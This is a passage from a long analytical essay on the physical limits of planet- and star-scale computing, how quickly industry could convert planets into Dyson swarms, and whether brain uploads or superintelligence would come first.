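Pumps could carry heat from the interior to large radiators in space, but the pipes take up room and the pumps use power. Sandberg estimates that, with one fast kind of circuit, only about a thousandth of a kilometre-sized computer could do computing, and the rest would be used for cooling. According to the 1999 mailing-list post, a planet-sized machine would use more than 99.999 per cent of its power to circulate coolant.

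### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies to erasing information, which a computer doesn't always have to do. The operation AND, for example, turns two bits into one and gives 1 only if both inputs are 1. When the answer is 0, the inputs could have been 00, 01 or 10, and the answer doesn't show which. Losing that information releases heat. The operation NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so it loses no information and has no minimum energy requirement.

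Engineers can compute AND without losing information by using a Toffoli gate, which has three inputs. It leaves the first two unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third starts as 0, it ends up as the AND of the first two, and because those are preserved, the step can run backwards. According to Lloyd, Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that reversible steps like this are enough for any computation. Reversible electronic circuits already existed when Lloyd wrote, and they gave off considerably less heat than ordinary ones.

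Reversible computing is also the best argument for turning a whole planet into a solid computer, because such machines give off much less heat when they run slowly. In Sandberg's blog post, a machine that runs at 3 per cent of full speed gives off a thousandth of the heat. It can then be a thousand times wider without melting, which gives it a billion times the volume and about 30 million times the computing power of the small, fast machine. Uploads running on it need not be slow, since a neuron does almost everything in milliseconds and the circuits Sandberg has in mind switch in about a trillionth of a second.

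His 1999 paper sketches a planet along these lines, which he calls Zeus. It is a diamond-like sphere with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and nearly twice Earth's mass, close to the largest that chemical bonds could hold up against its own gravity. Zeus does about $10^{49}$ operations per second, ten million times Bostrom's figure, at a temperature of 4 K. When it is that cold, the whole planet can radiate only $10^{10}$ watts, less than a fifth of what data centres used in 2025. This limits it to $2.6 \times 10^{32}$ bit erasures per second, so at most one operation in about 40 million billion can erase a bit.

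A society of uploads could not avoid erasing some information. Correcting an error means turning several possible wrong states into one right one, which is irreversible by definition. Wright (2023) makes the same point about star-sized computers in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*. Sandberg adds that the outside world is irreversible, so a computer can't always undo the input from its sensors. Uploads would also forget things, and permanently erasing a memory uses energy.

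The energy needed for erasure could still be small. An upload's stored state takes up about 3.5 petabytes, or $2.8 \times 10^{16}$ bits. Overwriting all of it once every second at 300 K would take at least 80 microwatts, thousands of times less than the half watt in the table. So no known law prevents a planet-sized computer from running a huge number of uploads. Bostrom's figure is possible, but only for a machine that hardly ever erases anything, and nobody has built one on any useful scale. Sandberg concludes that a planet-sized system would have to be reversible or consist mostly of storage.

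### Spreading the planet out

The other way to lose more heat is to have more surface. Earth has a surface of 510 million square kilometres. Spread into a thin sheet, the same matter could have hundreds of millions of times that area, and it would also collect sunlight. This is the idea behind a Dyson swarm. Each part follows its own orbit, with a solar panel facing the Sun, a computer behind the panel and a radiator on the far side.

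Wright works out the most such a swarm could do. He treats it as a thin sphere of radius $R$ around a star of radius $R_*$, surface temperature $T_*$ and total power $L$. Since it has to radiate everything it absorbs, its temperature is

$$T = T_*\sqrt{\frac{R_*}{R}}$$

For a swarm at Earth's distance from the Sun this is 394 K, a little above the boiling point of water. The greatest number of erasures per second is

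$$r = \frac{4}{3}\,\frac{L}{kT\ln 2}\left(1 - \frac{T}{T_*}\right)$$

The term in brackets is the share of sunlight that an ideal engine could turn into useful work. The factor of 4/3 appears because radiation carries away more entropy per unit of energy than ordinary heat does. With the Sun's values, $r$ is about $1.3 \times 10^{47}$. *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (Scharf and Witkowski, 2023) also gives about $10^{47}$ for a swarm at 290 K with 90 per cent efficiency.

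This is 100,000 times Bostrom's figure and does not require reversible computing. A planet's worth of matter could therefore reach $10^{42}$ if it were spread out. It would need collectors with about 17,000 times Earth's cross-section, which is less than a hundred-thousandth of the area of a full swarm.

Sandberg's design for a Dyson swarm, Uranos, would perform only $7.9 \times 10^{45}$ erasures per second. He says it converts 30 per cent of the Sun's light, but the $3 \times 10^{25}$ watts in his calculation are nearer 8 per cent. In *Matrioshka Brain* (2017), published in an undergraduate physics journal, Eddison, Marsden and colleagues estimate that a star could power a computer $9 \times 10^{18}$ times as powerful as Sunway TaihuLight, then the leading supercomputer. That machine drew about 15 megawatts, about as much as one upload would on today's chips, so their result is within a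 factor of about three of the table's.

Bradbury's Matrioshka Brain, named after Russian nesting dolls, has several shells, each running on the waste heat of the one inside it. *Reversible computing & MBrains* (1999), another post from the mailing-list discussion, describes shells that get cooler and need more radiator material the further out they are, until the last is nearly as cold as space. Scharf and Witkowski also raise the possibility of reusing waste heat in colder computers.

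Wright finds little or no advantage in nesting shells. How much the whole structure can compute depends on how much disorder it can radiate away, which depends on the temperature of its outermost shell. A single shell of the same size could therefore do as many calculations. The gain from recycling heat comes from the structure being large and cold, and it is small relative to the extra area required. A swarm at Neptune's distance could do nearly six times as many calculations as one at Earth's distance, but it would need 900 times the area.

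In *Dyson Spheres* (2020), Wright thought larger spheres might have a great advantage because they extract more work from starlight and use less energy to erase each bit. In a later paper, he took the amount of matter into account and concluded that small, hot swarms usually make the best use of it. On his formula, calculations per square metre peak at about 1.8 times the star's radius, where a shell would reach 4,300 K and melt. Builders would presumably choose the closest orbit their hardware could survive.

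### How far apart the parts can be

Light takes about 42 milliseconds to cross Earth's diameter, which would feel like nearly 12 hours to a mind sped up a million times. In Uranos, the average delay between distant parts is 660 seconds. That would be tolerable for exchanging letters at human speed, but would feel like about 21 years to the faster mind.

Signal delay also limits the size of a single mind. A human mind acts as a whole over hundreds of milliseconds, so Sandberg estimates that one running at normal speed could extend over 30,000 kilometres before delays slowed it down. By the same reasoning, a mind running a million times faster could extend over only 30 metres. Even if it were as efficient as a brain, it would use 20 megawatts within that space. No design can do well at both fast thought and cooling, because fast thought requires packing matter together and getting rid of heat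 requires spreading it out.

Wiring makes planet-sized minds even harder to build. The number of components in a sphere grows with the cube of its radius, but the total volume of the links between distant components grows with the fourth power, because the links also get longer. In Zeus, the links take up about 2,200 times as much room as the processors. The processors form a layer only 1,350 metres thick, and the links fill the interior.

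None of this reduces the number of operations per second, but it affects what they can be used for. A swarm could easily hold many separate cities of uploads that exchanged messages, but it would make a very slow single mind. Sandberg suggests a hierarchy in which small groups run fast and the civilisation as a whole decides slowly. The universe might seem frozen to individual members but move at a convenient pace for the civilisation's collective decisions.

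The table assumes human speed throughout. At a speed-up of a million, the sunlight that runs 12 billion uploads would run only 12,000.

### Matter, energy or heat

All of Earth's sunlight would supply 3 million times the power that today's data centres use. Energy and the need to shed heat limit how much computing the planet could support, while the supply of matter is hardly a constraint. An Nvidia server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, or 16 kilograms per chip. At that weight, the machines for 12 billion uploads would have less than a billionth of Earth's mass. Using more of the planet's matter to build extra machines would be pointless, because it would not increase the sunlight available to them or the heat they could shed.

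The next step, to the whole output of the Sun, is an increase by a factor of 2 billion. Collecting all that light would take a planet's worth of matter. Wright estimates that a shell one centimetre thick at Earth's distance from the Sun would need roughly the mass of Earth. Mercury, spread over the same area, would provide a little over a kilogram per square metre, which might be enough for thin collectors. The solar panels now in orbit cover about 0.1 square kilometres and block about $10^{-19}$ of the Sun's light.

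The computers could easily outweigh the solar collectors. With today's servers, the $3 \times 10^{19}$ uploads that the Sun could power would need about $9 \times 10^{24}$ kilograms of hardware, or one and a half times the mass of the Earth.

Once a swarm catches all the sunlight, taking apart another planet helps only if the uploads' computers need the extra matter. If uploads ran as efficiently as brains, the Sun could power $1.9 \times 10^{25}$ of them. Sandberg puts all the matter outside the Sun, except hydrogen and helium, at $1.7 \times 10^{26}$ kilograms, or about 9 kilograms per upload. The four rocky planets alone would provide about 600 grams per upload. If a computer that efficient weighed more than 600 grams, matter would set the limit and the cores of the giant planets would be worth using. But Sandberg also cites a design by Drexler for molecular memory that could hold an upload's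 3.5 petabytes in a cube less than a fifth of a millimetre wide. With hardware anywhere near that compact, one planet would provide more than enough matter.

If all eight billion people now alive became uploads, they would use 160 gigawatts at a brain's efficiency, about three times what data centres used in 2025. Even on today's chips, the sunlight reaching Earth would be enough to run them. Migration by choice therefore gives nobody a reason to dismantle a planet, though copying uploads might. On today's chips, a population of eight billion uploads would outgrow Earth's sunlight after doubling once, and would need the Sun's entire output after about 31 more doublings.

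## How fast planets could be converted, and whether that could precede a singularity

How soon a growing population of uploads could use all of Earth's sunlight, or all of the Sun's, depends on how fast industry could build the collectors and computers. If the power available to computers doubles every $t_2$ years, growing from $P_0$ to $P_1$ takes

$$t = t_2 \log_2 \frac{P_1}{P_0}$$

The logarithm is the number of doublings. Going from the power that data centres used in 2025 to all of Earth's sunlight takes about 22, and going to the Sun's whole output takes about 53. If growth had started in 2025 and never slowed down, it would reach the two levels in these years:

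| Doubling time | All of Earth's sunlight | The Sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 2348 | 2814 |
| 5 years | 2133 | 2288 |
| 1 year | 2047 | 2078 |
| 1 month | 2027 | 2029 |

Hanson puts the economy's doubling time at fifteen years for the industrial era and estimates one month for an upload economy. Industry isn't doubling every month yet, so the dates in the last row are useful only for their spacing. If monthly doubling began in 2050 from the same starting power, industry's power use would reach the Sun's whole output in 2054.

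The size of the target has little effect on the estimated conversion time, because a target a thousand times larger adds only about ten doublings. An error in the doubling time matters more, because it changes the whole estimate by the same factor.

Data centres can also grow easily at first, because they use less than 2 per cent of the world's electricity and could go through about six doublings just by outbidding other customers for it. After that they can grow only as fast as the power supply, so their recent growth is a poor guide to the later doublings.

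### Taking Mercury apart

The best-known design for converting a planet quickly is in *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013). The paper examines whether a civilisation could send probes to every galaxy within reach, using a Dyson swarm made from Mercury to power the launches.

Work begins with a square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. The panels power machines that mine rock and fire it into space, where factories turn it into collectors. The collectors orbit the Sun and beam power back to Mercury, so the miners can dig faster and the factories can make more collectors. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that:

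- a third of the sunlight that hits the collectors reaches Mercury as useful power
- a tenth of that power launches material, and processing and waste take the rest
- it takes five years to turn the material into collectors and put them in the right orbit
- half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors

On these assumptions Mercury is gone in 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass leaves in the last four years.

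The five-year delay matters most, as a simplified version of the model shows. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, a square metre of collector receives about 9,000 watts, of which 300 go into launching rock. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about nine megajoules, so each square metre launches roughly a tonne a year. Half of that is enough for 135 square metres of new collector, at the 3.92 kilograms per square metre that Armstrong and Sandberg allow. Let $A$ be the area of the swarm, $a = 135$ the new area per square metre per year, and $T = 5$ years the delay. Then

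$$\frac{dA}{dt} = a\,A(t - T)$$

and the swarm grows exponentially at a rate $r$ that satisfies $r = a\,e^{-rT}$. This gives $r \approx 0.98$ per year, or a doubling every eight and a half months. Halving the collectors' efficiency would lengthen the project by only 13 per cent, but doubling the delay to ten years would lengthen it by almost 80 per cent. The five years are a guess, since nobody has built a factory in space that makes anything like a solar collector from raw rock.

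Heat is a more serious problem. The blogger thequantummilkman criticises the design on this point in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, and Armstrong and Sandberg's own numbers show the difficulty. Pulling Mercury apart against its gravity takes $1.8 \times 10^{30}$ joules, which the Sun emits in about 80 minutes. But if launching takes only a tenth of the power, everything else in the project uses nine times as much energy. If all of that turned into heat on the planet during the last four years, the surface would reach about 13,000 K. Even 1 per cent of it would heat the surface to 4,200 K, far above the melting point of rock.

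The builders could do the processing in orbit and let the departing rock carry away the remaining heat. In the 1 per cent case, each kilogram would have to leave about 500 degrees hotter than it started. If the heat could escape only by radiation from a surface at 1,000 K, the limit Sandberg gives for molecular machinery, the job would take about 1,200 years. Three decades is therefore optimistic, even for builders with all the right machines.

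The 31 years also don't include the time needed to develop those machines. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people can automate any task they can perform, and they expect AI and self-replicating machines to be plausible "over the next few millennia".

### How fast automated factories could double

AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* estimates that if AI supplied all the labour, physical output on Earth would double roughly every year, compared with every few decades now. The estimate is based on input-output tables, the US government's record of what each industry buys from every other. These tables show how much steel, electricity and machinery it takes to make more of each.

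Forethought, a research organisation, made a similar argument in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Forethought researchers Davidson and MacAskill, divides the process into three phases. First, AI makes human workers more productive by giving them expert instructions at each step. Then autonomous machines build copies of themselves. Finally, atomically precise manufacturing would assemble products atom by atom.

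The first phase can't provide many doublings, because better instructions don't create more workers. The second phase removes that limit. Davidson and MacAskill think the case for a self-reinforcing loop is stronger for physical industry than for software. One reason to agree is that another robot factory needs more of the same machines but no new ideas, while each software improvement may be harder to find than the last.

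Davidson and MacAskill also discuss the case for output doubling every week, though they accept that natural resources would limit growth. At that rate 53 doublings would take about a year, but the rate could not last that long. Mercury takes 88 days to orbit the Sun, and a collector would need many weeks to reach its place in the swarm. On Earth, weekly doubling would use up all the sunlight in about five months, and factories would compete for ore, land and cooling long before then.

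A yearly doubling seems the most reasonable figure for the early years of full automation, because it relies on known industrial processes. At that rate, industry would be using the Sun's whole output about half a century after full automation began. Weekly doubling depends on manufacturing methods that nobody has demonstrated.

### Computing in orbit so far

The first computers designed for this kind of growth are already in space, though they are tiny. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's Project Suncatcher plan. Its example is a cluster of 81 satellites within a one-kilometre radius that would carry Google's AI chips and exchange data by laser. A solar panel in the right orbit can produce up to eight times as much power as one on the ground, according to Google Research's *Exploring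 a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design*.

Beals (2026) announced in *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit* that a prototype had reached orbit on 1 October 2026. It generates up to one kilowatt, which is 26 doublings below the power of the data centres of 2025. The Vanguard USA's *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 on a TPU in orbit* (2026) reports that it can run only one of its four chips at a time, for about 20 minutes at a stretch. Heat is also a constraint, because radiators can shed about 300 watts per square metre, according to Information Age's *Pings in space*. One upload on today's chips would need 47,000 square metres of radiator, about six or seven football pitches.

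SpaceX has much larger plans. In January 2026 it asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites in the United States, for permission to launch up to a million orbital data centres. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes the company describing the system as the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that can use all the power of its star.

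SpaceX's first design delivers 120 kilowatts of sustained computing power, according to TechSpot (2026). A million of these would supply 120 gigawatts, a little over twice what data centres used in 2025 and enough to run some 8,600 uploads on today's chips. More than 51 further doublings would still be needed.

Space Connect reports a more ambitious calculation from the filing, in which launching a million tonnes of satellites a year, at 100 kilowatts per tonne, would add 100 gigawatts annually. SpaceX sees a long-term path to a terawatt a year and says its Starship rocket could eventually fly every hour with 200 tonnes on board. Hourly flights would carry 1.75 million tonnes a year, or 175 gigawatts, so adding a terawatt a year would take nearly six flights an hour. Even at that rate, matching the sunlight that reaches Earth would take 170,000 years. Doing it much sooner would require the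 rate of building to keep doubling.

The FCC approved the plan in November 2026, with conditions. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026) gives the deadlines:

| Deadline (25 November) | Satellites in operation |
|---|---|
| 2033 | 1 |
| 2035 | 100,000 |
| 2038 | 500,000 |
| 2040 | 1,000,000 |

SpaceX, which has just over 11,000 satellites in orbit today, had asked for an exemption from such deadlines. L.A. Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026) reports that Amazon's satellite company, Viasat and the American Astronomical Society opposed the application, and that the objections included the risk of collisions. Cost is another obstacle. Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?* gives current launch prices of $1,500 to $2,900 per kilogram, while Google's plan depends on about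 $200. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think prices could fall that far by the mid-2030s.

If SpaceX met every deadline and then kept to the pace of the last two years, doubling every two years, it would reach the Sun's whole output around 2143. But at 100 kilowatts per tonne, satellites that turned a quarter of the Sun's light into electricity would weigh about three times as much as Mercury. Rockets from Earth couldn't carry that much, so the builders would have to start mining and manufacturing in space, and none of the satellites planned so far can build another satellite.

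### Why conversion needs AI or uploads first

The fast estimates all assume that machines do nearly all the work. To see why, suppose 100,000 people were enough to build and run the data centres of 2025 and the power stations that supply them. The world has about 3.5 billion workers, but with the same number of workers per watt, using all of Earth's sunlight would take about 310 billion, and using the Sun's whole output would take nearly $10^{21}$.

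Ordinary industrial robots wouldn't solve this, because they rely on people to repair them and to change the process when something unexpected happens. On Mercury, the miners would dig through rock into a metal core, and each would need different tools. Machines working alone for decades would need to do roughly all the work of human engineers. AI of at least human ability or uploads in robot bodies could do it.

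Living things are a possible counterexample. An acorn grows into a tree that makes more acorns, without any understanding, and Armstrong and Sandberg mention programmed cells and modified animal brains as possible routes to self-replicating machines. They also describe a probe, designed by Robert Freitas in 1980, that would need only basic AI. It would weigh 500 tonnes and take 500 years to copy itself, so 53 doublings would take more than 26,000 years. Human-level minds may not be strictly necessary to convert a planet, but nobody has a design for a simple replicator that is also fast and can make computers. Inventing one might well be harder than building human-level AI.

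If AI runs the factories, AGI will have arrived before the conversion. Superintelligence probably will have too, since an AI that can manage a whole industrial economy can presumably do AI research. Metaculus forecasters expect about 28 months between a weak form of AGI and superintelligence. In that time, an economy that doubled every year would complete two of the 53 doublings it needs. If it doubled every month, starting the day weak AGI arrived, it would complete 28, enough to use the sunlight that reaches Earth but not the Sun's total output.

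If uploads run the factories, the conversion could come before superintelligence. Uploads would first have to become numerous and cheap enough to do most of the world's work. They would then have to either choose not to build a superintelligence or fail to build one until the conversion was complete. With yearly doubling, uploads running at five times human speed would experience more than 260 years before the swarm was finished, which is a long time for a civilisation of engineers not to develop AI.

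Planetary conversion is therefore a consequence of a singularity or of a mature upload economy. It can't explain why uploads would come first, because only a very large population of uploads would need a planet's worth of computers, and by then either uploads or the singularity would already have come first. A smaller build-out, such as SpaceX's, wouldn't help uploads much either, because uploading still lacks a scanned brain and the rules of plasticity, and AI companies would get any extra computers first.

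### Centuries of ordinary growth

Conversion could also come first if the singularity took a very long time. If industry doubled every 15 years, its power use would match the sunlight reaching Earth after about 320 years and the Sun's whole output after about 790. If it doubled every 25 years, these would take about 540 and 1,300 years. Either rate would leave plenty of time for uploading, since even the neuroscientists' median estimate for a human emulation is 2125.

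Energy use would have to keep growing for much longer than the industrial era has lasted so far, and better efficiency and a shrinking population could both slow that growth. Catastrophes would have to be rare or brief. People would also have to agree to move industry into space before it used all the sunlight reaching Earth.

The labour required makes this history hard to believe. On the illustrative figures above, the number of workers per watt would have to fall by a factor of about 90 to use Earth's sunlight and about 200 billion to use the Sun's full output. Automation would therefore have to improve enormously over the centuries without anyone using it to build a superintelligence. If there were a 1 per cent chance each year that somebody did, the chance of avoiding it would be 4 per cent over 320 years and about one in 2,800 over 790 years. For even odds over 790 years, the yearly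 chance would have to stay below 0.09 per cent.

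## What each order does to the expected dates

Uploading and superintelligence could each make the other arrive sooner. Uploaded researchers who think fast could do decades of AI research in a short time, and a superintelligence could do much of the neuroscience that uploading still needs. How much time either would save depends on how much of the remaining work is thinking rather than waiting for physical processes.

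### How long an upload era would last

In an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, Hanson guessed that the upload era "may only last a year or two". He didn't claim to know what might follow. Uploads in his scenario typically run at 1,000 times human speed, so to them the era would last one or two thousand years.

On the website for *The Age of Em*, Hanson derives this length from his sequence of ever-faster eras, each of which has contained a similar total number of humans. Elsewhere he gets a similar answer from the pace of AI research. He estimated that AI was about three centuries away at past rates of progress, or 20 doublings of an economy that doubles every 15 years. If uploads arrive halfway through, ten doublings remain, and an economy that doubles every month would complete them in ten months. But perhaps half of an upload economy's growth would come from making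 more uploads, which wouldn't advance AI research, so the era would last 20 months.

Leaving out that last adjustment, the estimate is

$$\text{length of the era} \approx \frac{Y}{15} \times t_2$$

where $Y$ is the number of years of AI research left at the ordinary pace and $t_2$ is the doubling time of the upload economy.

| AI research left when uploads arrive | Economy doubles every month | Every year | Every 7.5 years |
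|---|---|---|---|
| 150 years | 10 months | 10 years | 75 years |
| 15 years | 1 month | 1 year | 7.5 years |

The last column is for the growth rate that would already amaze Caplan. Hanson's estimate of a year or two therefore holds only if AI is still very far off when uploads arrive and the economy grows as fast as he expects. That period also ends at human-level AI, and superintelligence could take longer.

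Uploads can't bring superintelligence forward by more than the time remaining when they arrive. If uploads arrived in 2050, they could save up to 150 years if superintelligence would otherwise have come in 2200, but at most five if it would otherwise have come in 2055. For someone who thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that uploads come first, even a 50-year saving in that case brings the expected date of superintelligence forward by only six months.

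### What a thousandfold speed-up saves

Suppose superintelligence is 20 years of research away for a team working at human speed. The team uploads, with a speed-up of $k$, and spends a share $f$ of the original 20 years waiting for experiments that run no faster than before. The calendar time is

$$T = 20\left(\frac{1-f}{k} + f\right) \text{ years}$$

| Share of time spent waiting | Speed-up of 1,000 | Speed-up of 5 |
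|---|---|---|
| None | 1 week | 4 years |
| 1 per cent | 11 weeks | 4.2 years |
| 10 per cent | 2 years | 5.6 years |
| 50 per cent | 10 years | 12 years |

The fast team finishes in a week if the work is all thinking. If a tenth of the work is waiting, the team needs about two years, and raising the speed-up to a million would save only a few days.

In AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario of AI development, AIs that do research are held back mostly by a shortage of computing power. In its version of September 2027, a company runs 300,000 copies of a model at about 50 times human thinking speed, so each copy does a year's thinking every week. Together they do as much thinking as 15 million people, but progress on algorithms speeds up only about 50-fold because the company doesn't have enough computing power to run all their experiments. These numbers are guesses about an imaginary company.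 Uploads would probably face a worse shortage, since running each one would take thousands of chips that could otherwise be used for experiments.

Some of Hanson's critics think the upload era would be too short to matter. They imagine a million top researchers, each running a million times faster than a human, completing three centuries of AI research in a tenth of a second. Hanson replies that this workforce would cost at least as much as a trillion uploads at human speed, so the upload economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could pay for it. He also says that research progress grows more like the square root of the number of researchers, but this doesn't help his case much. It cuts a speed-up of 100 billion to about 316,000, and three centuries of research would still take only eight hours. Cost and the wait for experiments are better objections. If experiments made up a tenth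 of the three centuries, they would still take 30 years.

### Why the first uploads would change little

If an upload running at human speed needs 20,000 H100-class chips, running one uploaded researcher 1,000 times faster would take about 20 million, slightly more than the world had at the end of 2025.

Nobody could simply pool all the chips to run one brain faster, either. In djbinder's calculation, the brain model advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, and every chip has to finish its part and exchange signals before the next step begins. At five times human speed, each step has to fit into 20 microseconds. Updating the neurons takes 11 of those, leaving 9 for the chips to communicate. At ten times human speed, each step has to fit into 10 microseconds, which is too short even to update the neurons. At a hundred times, the limit is one microsecond, about as long as a single message takes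 to cross the network and come back.

More chips would reduce the time spent on arithmetic but not the time messages take to travel between chips. At a speed-up of 1,000, a step lasts a tenth of a microsecond, in which light travels 30 metres. A building with 20 million of today's chips would be much wider than that, so a message could not cross it within a step. Different hardware, or a program that synchronised its chips less often, might get around this.

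The first uploaded researchers would probably run at no more than five times human speed, and there would be few of them. One per cent of the AI chips expected at the end of 2027 could run 50 uploads, which together would do as much thinking as 250 people. They would be useful, but hiring 250 people would cost a company far less.

An early upload would hardly affect the date of superintelligence, but a late one might be followed by superintelligence within months, unless AI had already got there without uploads. The stock of chips has been doubling about every ten months, so ten more doublings after 2027 would take until 2036. The world could then run 5,000 researchers at a speed-up of 1,000, if they had every chip and somebody had solved the problem with the messages. If chip production kept growing and the first upload came in 2064, the median date in Sandberg's model, there could be enough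 hardware to run a very large number of fast copies on the day the first scan worked.

### One dangerous transition or two

Bostrom's concern about uploads-first is that humanity would have to survive two dangerous transitions, because AI built from scratch can eventually become more powerful than any copied brain. Let $a$ be the risk of catastrophe from the arrival of uploads, $b$ the risk when uploads later build superintelligence, and $p$ the risk if biological humans build it first. Uploads-first is safer if

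$$1 - (1-a)(1-b) < p$$

Suppose $p$ is 20 per cent. If uploads bring a 5 per cent risk of their own, $b$ has to be below about 16 per cent, so the uploads must make superintelligence about a fifth safer than biological humans could. If they bring a 15 per cent risk, $b$ has to be below 6 per cent. (All of these percentages are invented.)

Eth expects $a$ to be small because billions of human-level minds already exist and none has taken over the world. Psychologists could also screen uploads for antisocial tendencies, which they can't do for an unfamiliar kind of AI. The Scientific American opinion piece *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* is more pessimistic, because a single upload could become a vast population of very fast thinkers. They might find a way to take all the income of biological humans, and they might not be conscious. Eth's comparison with people now alive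 is weak because none of them can make a million copies of themselves.

There are several reasons to expect a lower $b$. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's 2014 book, the second transition should be less explosive because the uploads would already be numerous and fast when the new AI appeared. Minds closer to an AI's own level would probably also find it easier to control. And the first group to make uploads might gain enough of a lead to develop AI without rivals close behind.

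Eth adds that uploads could help teach an AI human values. Some proposals have an AI learn values from people's behaviour and feedback, and fast uploads could supply far more of both in a year than biological people can. He also expects the public to want especially ethical people uploaded, but he accepts that in an economy like Hanson's, employers would choose the most profitable workers. The competition might also tempt companies to treat safety as optional.

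djbinder doubts that uploads would be more trustworthy than AI systems in the first place. Researchers can inspect the inside of a language model much more easily than a brain, and they will have put far more work into testing it. An emulation with small errors might turn out to be "effectively drunk or insane".

According to the reading-group guide, Bostrom thinks emulation probably lowers the risk of the first transition, but it's unclear to him whether this makes up for adding a second. The case for emulation is stronger if uploads and AI would arrive at about the same time anyway, and if humans seem unlikely to solve the AI control problem on their own.

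How much time uploads have to prepare for superintelligence depends on how long the upload era lasts and how fast they run. In a two-year era, uploads running 1,000 times as fast as humans would have 2,000 subjective years. At 5 times human speed they would have ten, which isn't much for a problem this hard. Eth's argument therefore works best with fast uploads, but everybody else would still have only two years to check what the uploads are building.

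### Research that stops short of an upload

A programme to build uploads could make AI arrive sooner without ever producing an upload, since AI companies could use its discoveries long before anyone copied a person. One critic of emulation research argues that this is the likely result. In the critic's view, the research does harm until it succeeds completely, which is unlikely because some of the discoveries it needs are so hard.

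The critic considers some ways to avoid this and doubts that any would work. The neuroscientists could keep their results secret, but a project this large would last many years and somebody would leak them. They could try to copy a brain without learning how it works, but they would need small working models to test their methods, and anyone who can copy a whole brain can copy a piece of cortex first. Or they could leave out plasticity, which is probably what AI developers would most like to have. A copy without it might behave like a person for half a minute, and a language model can already do about as much.

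Neuroscientists might also use machine learning to fill the gaps in a brain model. The critic thinks the filled-in parts would make the model more capable without making it more human. The model might pass for a person at first, then slowly become something else as its artificial learning rules changed it.

djbinder has tried to put a number on the effect. In his estimate, $100 million spent on emulation before AGI would bring AGI forward by about a day. If AGI is $Y$ years away and neuroscience accounts for 3 per cent of progress in AI, neuroscience will contribute $0.03Y$ years of that progress. The $100 million is about 7 per cent of one year's spending on the relevant neuroscience, so it is $0.07/Y$ of the spending over the whole period:

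$$0.03\,Y \times \frac{0.07}{Y} = 0.0021 \text{ years} \approx 0.8 \text{ days}$$

The 3 per cent comes partly from a list of 20 major advances behind today's AI. djbinder thinks only two of them, the idea of an artificial neural network (1958) and a design for processing images (1989), drew directly on neuroscience. He considers zero the single most likely figure for the future.

The critic replies that neuroscience has contributed little to AI because it hasn't yet got very far, so we can't infer much from its record about what would happen once emulation was close. The critic also cites Flourish, a company with $500 million that hopes to find the brain's core algorithm, as a sign that AI developers would use whatever they could learn from neuroscience.

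djbinder does allow for a sudden breakthrough. He supposes a 20 per cent chance per decade that neuroscience will find something AI is missing and bring it forward by five years. That raises the 3 per cent to 10 per cent, and the effect of the $100 million to between two and three days.

The two estimates mostly concern different programmes. djbinder's is for a small one that would end a long way from an upload, whereas the critic is worried about one that nearly succeeds. A serious attempt would cost tens of billions of dollars, many times what the world now spends each year on this kind of neuroscience, and the 3 per cent estimate could hardly still apply. If such a programme had a 20 per cent chance of a discovery that brought AI forward by five years, it would bring AI forward by a year on average. But the discovery would have to come at least five years before AI would otherwise arrive,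 and djbinder expects AGI within five to ten years, so a large programme that started now would probably be too late to have its full effect.

A small programme wouldn't speed up uploading much either. djbinder estimates that spending $100 million before AGI would bring uploads forward by about a week, since an AGI would soon redo most of the work.

### Uploading after AI

If AGI arrived tomorrow and quickly led to superintelligence, djbinder thinks a human upload would still take about six months in the most optimistic case, and more plausibly over a year. Tracing neurons and designing experiments would take a superintelligence hardly any time. The physical work would take longer:

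| Step | What takes the time | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the rules of plasticity | Neurons grown in dishes have to mature | 1 to 3 months per batch |
| Testing everything on mice | Each round means scanning a brain, running it and fixing the method | Several months, at an optimistic 2 months per round |
| Preparing the human brain | Chemicals have to soak into the tissue | Several weeks |
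| Imaging it | 16,000 instrument-years of microscope work | 1 year with 16,000 microscopes, 3 months with 64,000 |

These steps mostly have to happen in order. The first mouse tests mean little until the rules are roughly known, and nobody should destroy a human brain until the process works in mice. The six-month schedule assumes that computer simulations can replace most of the dish experiments, that everything succeeds the first time, and that somebody spends about $10 billion on equipment.

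A careful team might also test the method on monkeys. The team would then have to find out whether an upload stays the same person. If the upload runs at five times human speed, observing a year of its life takes ten weeks.

Laboratory space shouldn't be a problem. Technicians would cut the brain into 1.2 million cubes, each a millimetre wide, and swell them in gel. djbinder's appendix gives the swollen cubes a width of 16 centimetres, but a millimetre enlarged 16 times is 1.6 centimetres. About 27 litres of gel would be in use at any time, a thousandth of what he allows for.

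djbinder doubts that a superintelligence could find a much faster way to scan. Magnetic scanners lose the signal at the scale of a synapse, and light scatters before it gets deep into the brain. Reading a 2-petabyte wiring diagram out of a living brain in one day would require about 185 gigabits per second, and nobody knows how to get data out that fast without damaging the tissue.

This is a good argument against improved versions of present scanners. It is weaker against new technology, and djbinder admits that he hasn't tried very hard to think of what a superintelligence might invent. A superintelligence might, for example, build the nanoscale probes that Eth considers necessary for emulation.

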